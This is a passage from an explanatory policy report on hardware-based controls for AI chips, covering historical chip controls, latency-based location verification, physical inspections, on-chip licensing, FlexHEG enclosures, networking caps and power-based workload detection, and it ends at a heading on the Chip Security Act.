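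Intel has also used the number for licensing. According to Lenovo's *Intel® PPIN*, administrators must supply it to enable Intel On Demand, a scheme for activating extra features in a chip after purchase. Intel presumably needs the number to tie each activation to a single chip. This is close to an on-chip licence, except that the owner pays to gain a feature, while under the AI chip proposals an owner whose licence expired would lose the use of a working chip.

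The PPIN probably survived when the Pentium III's serial number did not partly because it has different customers. A serial number in a home computer can identify a person, while one in a server usually identifies a piece of company property. Access also differs. The operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, reads the PPIN from the chip and passes it to administrators, who have their own reasons to want it. In 1999 any program could read the Pentium III's number, and the demand for it came from website operators rather than the computer's owner.

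### What separated the failures from the survivors

| Control | Who wanted it | Could buyers avoid it? | Could anyone change it after sale? | Why it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper, 1993–96 | US government | Yes, by buying other encryption | No, the keys and access function were fixed in the chip | Hardly anyone outside government bought it |
| WAPI as a replacement for Wi-Fi, 2003–04 | Chinese government | Not legally in China | Never tested, as China suspended the rule before the deadline | Foreign chipmakers and the US government resisted, and China had no good substitute for Wi-Fi |
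| WAPI alongside Wi-Fi in phones, from 2009 | Chinese government | Phone makers could not, but users could ignore it | Yes, by software update | Lasted, because it was cheap to add and phones needed official approval |
| Pentium III serial number, 1999–2000 | Intel | Only by buying an older chip or another maker's | Software could hide the number but not remove it | Privacy groups protested, and Intel expected little benefit |
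| Nvidia's mining limit, 2021–22 | Nvidia | Yes, with older cards, mining cards or workarounds | Yes, by a new driver | Ethereum mining ended |
| Server chip number (PPIN) | Intel and AMD | Owners need not use it | No, the number is set at the factory | Lasted, because it is useful to the chip's owner |

None of these controls ended simply because somebody broke it. The flaw Blaze found damaged Clipper's reputation, but the chip would have had few customers anyway. Nvidia kept using its limit for more than a year after mistakenly releasing a driver that disabled it. A control can apparently survive considerable technical failure as long as its sponsor still wants it and buyers have no easy alternative.

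Being able to change a control after sale helped its sponsors as well as their opponents. Intel could calm a boycott in an afternoon without recalling any chips, and Nvidia could remove a restriction once it had no purpose. But the same flexibility let Nvidia undo its own limit by mistake. Clipper's designers avoided that risk by fixing the access function in hardware, so when Blaze found a flaw, they could promise to correct it only in cards they had not yet produced.

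Buyers' ability to avoid a control explains Clipper's failure much better than Intel's. Most people buying a new computer in 1999 were going to get an Intel processor, yet Intel backed down before the boycott could have cost it many sales. A company can drop a feature that is hurting its reputation, but a government that thinks its security is at stake may be more stubborn, as China was when it brought WAPI back five years after suspending it.

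The two controls that lasted also required very little of the people they affected. Phone makers added some software, and their customers went on using Wi-Fi. Server owners got a number that helped them trace faults. Neither control stops owners from doing something they could otherwise do with their hardware, whereas Nvidia's limit did and an on-chip licence for AI would.

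## How can anyone verify where an AI chip is?

Location verification would restrict a chip's owner less than an on-chip licence, because the chip would run equally well anywhere and someone else would just have evidence of where it was. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, often has no such evidence after a sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) cites an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a range from tens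 of thousands to a million.

IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. GPS would not solve the problem, because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to the report. GPS would also rely on the chip to report its own position, which a smuggler would want to falsify.

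### Timing a signed reply

The method needs trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. Suppose a company has bought a chip for a data centre in Singapore. A landmark elsewhere in the city sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The landmark checks the signature, as in ordinary attestation, but also measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signed reply.

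According to an unsigned design paper with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, most AI chips can't run this exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same computer passes the messages back and forth. That processor must not be able to produce the signatures on its own. The owner also has to open the data centre's firewall to the landmark, because firewalls typically block such messages.

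Because nobody can predict the number, a chip in Shenzhen can't sign it in advance for an accomplice to send from a laptop in Singapore. The number has to reach the chip and the signature has to come back during the timed exchange.

The landmark can then calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip:

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the signal's speed, t is the measured round-trip time and p is the chip's processing time. The landmark divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the landmark overestimates p, the chip will seem closer than it is, so the safe choice is to set p to zero and accept a larger possible area.

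If the reply reaches the Singapore landmark in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, and a round trip over that distance takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler might have a radio or laser link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. The table gives the limits for both speeds, with p set to zero.

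| Round-trip time | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | Does this rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one can come from a chip that is near or far. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply might be in Shenzhen, or it could still be in Singapore, behind a congested network or on a connection that takes a long detour. IAPS found that round-trip times for messages between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

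Suppose the only nearby landmark is in Osaka. In IAPS's example, a chip in Tokyo answers in 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. (Part of North Korea is inside the circle, but IAPS thought it extremely unlikely that a chip there could answer so quickly.) A chip resold to Shanghai would take 24.24 milliseconds each way. The circle would then have a radius of 4,848 km and include much of China but also all of Japan. This result would give an official grounds to question the owner, but not proof of smuggling.

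The burden of proof therefore falls on the owner, whose chip must reply quickly enough to show that it is in a permitted place. Honest owners with poor connections could find this hard. Based on some real network timings, IAPS expected that chips in permitted places might fail the test more than half the time if verifiers used the speed of light in a vacuum. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if its replies are consistently suspicious.

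A chip's owner can easily delay its replies. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that this would not help a smuggler, because attackers can only add delay, which enlarges the area where the chip might be. The argument is right if the verifier treats every slow reply as unresolved, but it is less reassuring if the verifier tries to work out the chip's position. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

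A smuggler could also reduce delay, because ordinary internet traffic is much slower than the physical limit. Leasing dark fibre, spare cable that carries no public traffic, would avoid much of the congestion. This could fool a verifier who expected typical internet delays, but the signal still couldn't travel faster than light does in glass. Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, so even a straight cable would need about 14 milliseconds for the round trip, while the chip in Tokyo took just over 9. A perfect radio or laser link, at the speed of light in a vacuum, would also take just over 9, which would be enough to imitate Tokyo. IAPS doubted that this was feasible, because switching the signal between cable and radio or laser also takes time. A landmark in Tokyo would make the deception much harder.

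### What more landmarks add

One landmark can place a chip within a circle, and several can narrow its location to the area where their circles overlap. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so it is inside the 400 km circle from the first example. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same chip in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of that city and cannot be in Singapore. An official could then ask why a chip registered in Singapore had moved to Malaysia.

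The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes two refinements to this. Each landmark would take about 20 measurements and use only the fastest, since congestion can only slow a message. The landmarks would also time messages to one another. Because the distances between them are known, these timings could be used to draw a curve of the greatest distance to expect for each delay, set so that about 95% of the measurements fell within it. This gives a tighter estimate than the physical limit, but it relies on statistics about normal traffic, so a smuggler with dark fibre could make it wrong. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses each landmark's past timings to work out how likely the chip is to be in each area and picks the most likely one.

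Landmarks can also be attacked. IAPS cites research in which someone who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. The risk is greatest for landmarks inside the country that wants to hide the chips. An anti-smuggling system only has to confirm that chips are still in permitted countries, so it can mostly rely on landmarks there.

Location verification would cost little compared with the profits of the largest chipmakers, even at the highest estimate. The 2024 IAPS report estimated that a few dozen landmarks at most would be enough, and that they would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost higher, at under $1 million to develop the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The landmark figure matches a network of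 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, an estimate Transformer attributes to IAPS.

### How accurate is it?

Estimates of accuracy vary widely, largely because they assume different numbers of landmarks. IAPS gave a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for methods of this type. The CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for a law to require location checks, says these checks can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). The unsigned design paper cites a study that achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines. Another study did about as well in the United States with 450.

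Those results may overstate how well the method would work against smugglers. Europe and the United States have dense, well-connected networks, whereas the smuggling routes that worry American officials run through Southeast Asia. The early researchers also had a different opponent in mind. Companies already use timed messages to check that their data stays in the right country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A smuggling ring with millions of dollars at stake will go to more trouble to defeat such checks than a cloud provider that quietly moves a customer's data to save money.

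*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests on Nvidia chips. Landmarks narrowed the position of a B200, a recent model, to 79 km in a region where the landmarks were close together. They narrowed the position of an older V100 only to 298 km because its nearest trustworthy landmark was farther away. The age of the chips did not cause the difference.

The accuracy a verifier needs depends on how close the chip is to a restricted country. An error of 300 km hardly matters for telling Singapore from Shenzhen. But Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so an error of that size could place a chip in the wrong country. For data centres this close to a restricted country, the unsigned design paper suggests using more landmarks or authenticated satellite signals, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

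Researchers have also demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call this version "rudimentary", and Transformer reports that its landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which rents out computing by use. Neither source gives timings or an error distance. The demonstration shows that an existing chip can take part in the exchange and that ordinary rented servers can act as landmarks, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

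Experts disagree about how soon a full system could be ready. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's feasibility as high but its precision as relatively low, and allows two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because a system for verifying a treaty between rival states would have to withstand government intelligence agencies. Much of the optimistic work comes from one think tank, IAPS, where Grunewald works.

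### What Nvidia has built

According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location verification based on communication delays between chips and its own servers, and the feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell, the generation of chips that includes the B200. Nvidia already offers a related free service, Fleet Intelligence, which helps owners of data-centre chips monitor them. Dorsey noted that its use was still voluntary in May 2026.

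The owner installs a small program called the host agent on each computer that contains the chips. According to Nvidia, the agent collects telemetry (routine measurements such as temperature, power use, errors and how busy each chip is) and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, where the owner can view it on a dashboard and set up alerts. The agent can read the computer's settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

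Fleet Intelligence also offers attestation. Once a day, or on request, the agent gets the chip's signed statement about its firmware and forwards it to a separate Nvidia service. The service compares the statement with the values genuine firmware should give and returns a pass or a fail.

Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence does not mention timing the replies or verifying a location. The dashboard can group computers into "compute zones" by physical or cloud location, but Nvidia does not describe any test of whether the computers enrolled in a zone are really there. An owner who wanted to mislead Nvidia could presumably also interfere with the agent, which runs on the owner's own computer, though forging the chip's signature would be much harder. To turn Fleet Intelligence into the kind of location check IAPS proposed, Nvidia would have to add landmarks that time the signed replies.

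The service monitors Vera Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper chips, but attestation works only on the first two, which are the newer generations. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so its owner gets the telemetry without the signed proof. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than of the chip, since the H100 demonstration relied on the chip's ability to prove its identity. It still matters for enforcement, because smugglers have already moved many H100s. The New York Times found vendors openly selling them at a market in Shenzhen, according to Transformer.

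### What the location leaves out

A verified location does not show who is using the chip. A company in Beijing can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and send them work over the internet. The landmark in Malaysia times only its own exchange with the chip, so the reply is equally fast whoever the customer is. This case is outside the scope of the system described in the unsigned design paper. To identify the customer, officials would need the cloud provider's records.

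This limitation is also the method's main privacy protection. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Mulligan that the check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". The check shows only that a particular chip answered a landmark and how long it took. That is less information than Fleet Intelligence's telemetry collects, and much less than a wiretap does.

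The method also can't find a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check starts only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it would miss a diversion during shipping or storage, when much of the smuggling happens. BIS could still notice that a chip was missing, but only if it kept a register of every exported chip and its expected location. An official could then ask why a chip that should have been running in Malaysia for three months had never responded.

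The main weakness is that anyone who copied a chip's secret key could let another device answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider such copying possible for someone with physical access, and they propose recognising each chip by features of its hardware instead. In small tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. The B200 and V100 tests used a similar idea, matching each reply to a pattern of tiny delays within the chip.

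### Sending someone to look

An inspector can check a chip's location without any special function on the chip. In the process Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner would send BIS or an approved auditor the export licence, a floor plan and a list of serial numbers before the visit. The inspector would then check a random sample of chips against the list, photograph them and report any discrepancies. This requires reliable records, because an inspector can't tell which chips are missing without knowing which ones should be there.

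An inspector can keep the job manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If a fraction f of a large stock is missing and the inspector asks to see n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For about a 90% chance, the inspector needs to request 22 chips if a tenth of the stock is missing, or about 230 if one in a hundred is missing.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved filling a facility with non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that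 equipment runs, and suggest that an inspector could use a cryptographic test to verify the identity of a switched-on chip. A replica could not pass, but the inspector would again be relying on the chip's key.

Travel and staff make visits expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider inspection by video. An auditor would direct an employee carrying a camera through the data centre and ask for particular racks to be opened. To guard against recorded or AI-generated footage, the auditor could have the employee hold up a code given during the call. Like the landmark's random number, the code prevents the owner from preparing the answer beforehand.

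Their most unusual suggestion is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner would struggle to get a chip from Shenzhen to the embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, and some owners might not like handing over expensive equipment to a foreign government, even for a few days.

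Inspections also tend to check only what the owner has declared. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on known facilities. Smugglers are unlikely to declare the data centres where they run missing chips, so inspectors could miss those sites too.

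Researchers who have compared the methods mostly want to combine them. At CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged timed messages and physical inspections the two best methods. A cost-benefit analysis summarised on CSET's *export controls* page found the messages more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections. Under a combined system, landmarks could send timed messages to every connected chip each day at little cost, and inspectors could visit the owners of chips that responded too slowly or not at all. Their CSET colleague Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that location verification has downsides but that the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifices. The Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject in Congress, would allow both methods,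 since Dorsey says its definition of location verification includes physical checks as well as software.

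## How could a chip verify or limit what it is used for?

A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not whether its owner is running a chatbot or training a new model. Engineers have proposed several ways to check or limit what a chip is used for. An on-chip licence restricts how much work a chip can do before someone approves more. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a second processor that checks the first one's work. Networking limits keep chips from exchanging data fast enough to train a large model together.

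Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Inference uses the finished weights to answer a question. Both use the same kind of arithmetic, so a single multiplication looks much the same in either.

### An allowance that runs out

Two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, described versions of on-chip licensing in 2024. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a more detailed design. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip, because the thief can disconnect it. In this design, the chip therefore stops by default and works only if it has recently received permission.

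When the chip powers on, it has an allowance of zero operations. It generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licence issuer, perhaps a regulator. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one, and the chip stops at zero. Each licence matches only one random number, so the owner can't use it twice. The messages can travel by any route, even on a hand-carried storage device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

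A single lock would be easy to attack. For example, an attacker might make the chip accept a false signature by disturbing its voltage during the check. Petrie would instead scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own allowance and signature check. Each block would also do a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. To get a working chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits that do these jobs.

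The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, so at four transistors per gate, each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would have about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) thinks the blocks would need more transistors to protect against voltage attacks and eavesdroppers who measure a circuit's power use. But even five times as many would be only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

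The blocks hold no secrets for a thief to extract, because the secret signing keys stay with the issuer. Someone who stole those keys could license any number of chips, and destroying every copy of the keys would eventually stop all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. Licences would last for days, so a short network failure would do no harm. A power cut could be more disruptive, because every chip would restart with an allowance of zero and need a new licence.

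A chip could also slow down when its licence expires, instead of stopping. RAND's version would have dropped to 1% of normal speed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated finer controls on an Nvidia A100 running language models. Making one of the chip's shared memory stores respond eight times more slowly made a model generate answers 80% more slowly, but hardly affected how fast it processed the question. Shrinking the same store to an eighth of its size had roughly the opposite effect. A throttle could therefore slow some kinds of work much more than others, though nobody has yet built this one into a chip.

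### How far an allowance goes

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and receives an allowance of 10^21:

10^21 / 10^15 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A realistic speed is 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, the figure Petrie and Aarne (2025) give for the H100 in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The allowance shrinks with each operation rather than with time, so at half that speed it would last about 23 days.

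Now suppose a developer wants to use 10,000 of these chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Each chip's share is:

10^26 / 10^4 = 10^22 operations

Each chip would need ten allowances and would run for about 116 days at full speed. The regulator would have nine chances to refuse a renewal, the first when the run was a tenth complete.

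With 100,000 chips, however, each chip's share would be 10^21 operations. One allowance per chip would cover the whole run, which would finish in 11.6 days without a renewal. To set a useful allowance, the regulator has to know how many chips are working together, which it can't learn from the count in one chip. The original 10,000 chips could also carry out a hundred separate runs of 10^24 operations each, which would use up their allowances exactly as one large run would.

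The count does not separate training from inference either, and a weather simulation would use up the allowance in the same way. The issuer alone decides whether to permit a use, and can base that decision on the customer or on other evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only for owners who have shown auditors what their chips were doing. Petrie mentions licences that would work only for particular models or approved tasks, but leaves them to future work.

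Licensing is better suited to controlling who can use a chip at all. Smuggled chips would stop working when their allowance ran out, unless a front company in a permitted country kept requesting licences and passing them on. To prevent that, the issuer would also need to check where the chips are.

### A second processor in a sealed box

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would collect much more information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes the design. David Dalrymple, who contributed to the paper, came up with the idea. Engineers would seal the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so the owner could not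 secretly give the chip work.

The guarantee processor would also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting everything on the H100's fastest link to other chips, which carries 900 gigabytes per second, would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

An owner could use the device only for verification, by having it sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train" without revealing the exact number or the model's weights. The device could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above a limit or halting one if the developer skipped a safety test. Whoever could change those rules would have considerable power over the chip's owner.

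The enclosure has to stop the owner from bypassing all this. One design has a fine wire mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which makes the device erase its secret keys. The device could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. IBM and a company called Private Machines already sell sealed cryptography devices that have the highest US government security rating. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, although someone broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat even the best enclosures. AI chips are also harder to seal, because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and the air or liquid that cools them has to pass through the wall.

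### Counting operations across many chips

A FlexHEG could distinguish one large training run from many small ones, because it would keep track of which chips had contributed to a result. This is harder than adding up totals, which can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 between them.

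Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. A's guarantee processor sends its data with the list "A: 2,000". B's processor adds "B: 1,000" and returns both entries. When two lists have an entry for the same chip, the processor keeps the larger number, so A ends up with 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

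In the earlier example, the single large run would produce a list of 10,000 chips with a total of 10^26 operations. The hundred small runs, if each used a hundred chips, would produce a hundred separate lists, each with a total of 10^24 operations.

A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data, which would reset the count. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to approve large amounts of outside data or make the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a wait of three months, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10^27 in stages. The wait would also inconvenience honest developers, who could not train on last week's news without an auditor's approval.

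To distinguish training from inference, the guarantee processor needs to check which operations the chip performed. In the most ambitious proposal, the developer's software declares each step as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results to check the declarations, then looks for the steps that update a model's weights. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip for this. They estimate that 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of declarations every second, too much for each device to store, so the devices would have to divide up the analysis. Nobody has worked out how to do this reliably.

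Records like these could also help show that something did not happen, such as a large secret training run. In 30 days, 10,000 chips running at 10^15 operations per second can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If signed records account for 2.5 × 10^25 of them, no more than about 10^24 are left for unrecorded work.

Even a perfect record would not reveal the user's intentions. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model searches software for security flaws, and the computation is the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. The device also cannot track a result after it is moved to ordinary hardware, where someone could train an exported model further. A developer could get around a size limit by training several models within the limit and joining them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so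 the limit would still have some effect.

### Chips that cannot work together

Networking limits rely on the fact that training needs far more communication between chips than inference does. To train a large model, developers usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and different data. After every batch, the groups exchange gradients, which are proposed corrections to all the model's weights. For inference, a group only needs to receive questions and send answers.

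RAND's 2024 version, called a "fixed set", would have built the limit into the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would put it in the network equipment instead. Each pod of 128 chips would have fast internal links but only a slow connection to anything outside.

The report bases its numbers on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a full set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes, and during training each pod has to send one every 6.2 seconds:

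810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second

For inference, the same pod needs to take in only about 85 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

Developers can narrow the gap by compressing gradients and exchanging them less often. The report assumes that each method cuts traffic a hundredfold, which reduces what training needs to 13 megabytes per second. It therefore suggests a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which would make training about 100 times slower but still let the text through.

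Loading the model itself over such a slow connection would take 75 days, so a physical switch would open a fast link perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors and cameras would check that the link closed again. An owner could sneak gradients out while the link was open, but about 28,000 batches would pass between exchanges. In the experiments the report cites, groups exchanged gradients at least once every 500 batches, and the models were far smaller.

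A pod could still train a small model on its own. Its 128 chips would need about 25 years to complete 10^26 operations at 10^15 operations per second each. The cap makes large training runs impractical without identifying what any pod is doing, but it has no effect on harmful inference that fits inside a pod.

One trend that could weaken these limits is training over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one case, the groups of chips exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, but the methods are improving.

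Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. Developers now often train a model by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones. A pod that writes those answers looks as if it is doing inference, even though its work is part of a training run. The cap would still slow this kind of training, because the pod regularly needs a fresh copy of the weights.

### What existing hardware can already measure

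Some of these designs could reuse parts of today's chips. According to Ansari, the H100 already has performance counters, which programmers use to find out why software is slow. They record the chip's operations, memory use, power and traffic with other chips. Using these counters would be the cheapest way to count operations, and a chipmaker could add a limit that depends on a licence. But Ansari considers this the weakest approach against an owner who wants to cheat, because firmware can access the counters and they weren't designed to resist tampering.

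The guarantee processor might not have to be new either. Petrie and Aarne note that each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors for managing the chip, and new firmware could make one of them the guarantee processor. Only Nvidia could do this, since the chip accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. Another company could more easily replace the network card, which connects a computer's AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already installs its own cards in some Nvidia systems. The card handles traffic to other computers and can also read the AI chip's memory, but an attacker might be able to falsify what it reads.

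Researchers have made more progress with electrical power, which an inspector can measure without relying on the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of its power draw. Their classifier used the recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The step that updates the weights was especially easy to recognise. The 97% figure applies only to work that nobody had tried to disguise.

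Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data for a whole data centre to test ways of disguising AI training. Their method looks for the rhythm in power use that comes from many chips repeating the same training step together. It caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of the eight disguises tested, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step was effective. At its most extreme, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small trials, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

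Nvidia's chips also report their own power use and similar readings, some of which its Fleet Intelligence service already collects. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses such readings to distinguish training from other work without slowing the chip. Its data include 93 training tasks, 59 of them disguised. The chip's owner might tamper with the readings, as with Fleet Intelligence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses separate sensors to measure the current supplied to an H200.

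### How soon could they be ready?

Most of the enforcement designs still exist only on paper. The table compares Ansari's April 2026 ratings with the proposers' own estimates. "Near-term" means that a design needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it.

| Design | Rating in April 2026 | Proposers' estimate | Could it cover chips already sold? |
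|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing through firmware | Near-term with existing security features; requires R&D to resist governments | Within a year | Yes, if the maker signs an update and the owner installs it |
| Licensing through security blocks | Requires R&D | Years to design, and longer to replace older chips | No |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips | Requires R&D | 2 to 4 years if it is easy to fit | Yes, with physical access |
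| FlexHEG built into new chips | Requires R&D | 3.7 to 7.9 years | No |
| Networking limits in outside equipment | Near-term | Minor changes to existing technology | Yes, with inspections |
| Networking limits inside the chip | Speculative | None | No |

A partial FlexHEG prototype exists and takes detailed power measurements, but the complete system is much further off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules" and recommends working on licensing and networking limits in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* was more optimistic about one version, estimating that engineers could design and test it in under two years. All these estimates assume that someone pays for the work and that chipmakers or data-centre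 owners cooperate.

The one-year estimate for firmware comes from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie. Firmware licensing requires a chip to reject unsigned firmware, prevent a return to older versions and store data securely when the power is off. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. But a chip that never receives the update will keep working without a licence, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. Firmware licensing would therefore work best on chips that ship with it installed.

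Controls built into new hardware take time to arrive because new chips must be designed and old ones replaced. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs. Based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, they add another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful in developing the most advanced models. Older chips without controls could still train smaller models and run finished ones after that.

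## Who wants controls on AI chips, who resists, and what is required now?

Most ways of checking or limiting how a chip is used are years from being ready, and American politicians have focused on tracking where chips go, which is easier. Their main proposal is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a version in the House. In early December 2026 it had not become law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. By then Nvidia, which had earlier denounced built-in controls, was requiring some customers to use its own tracking tool.

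### What the first version asked for

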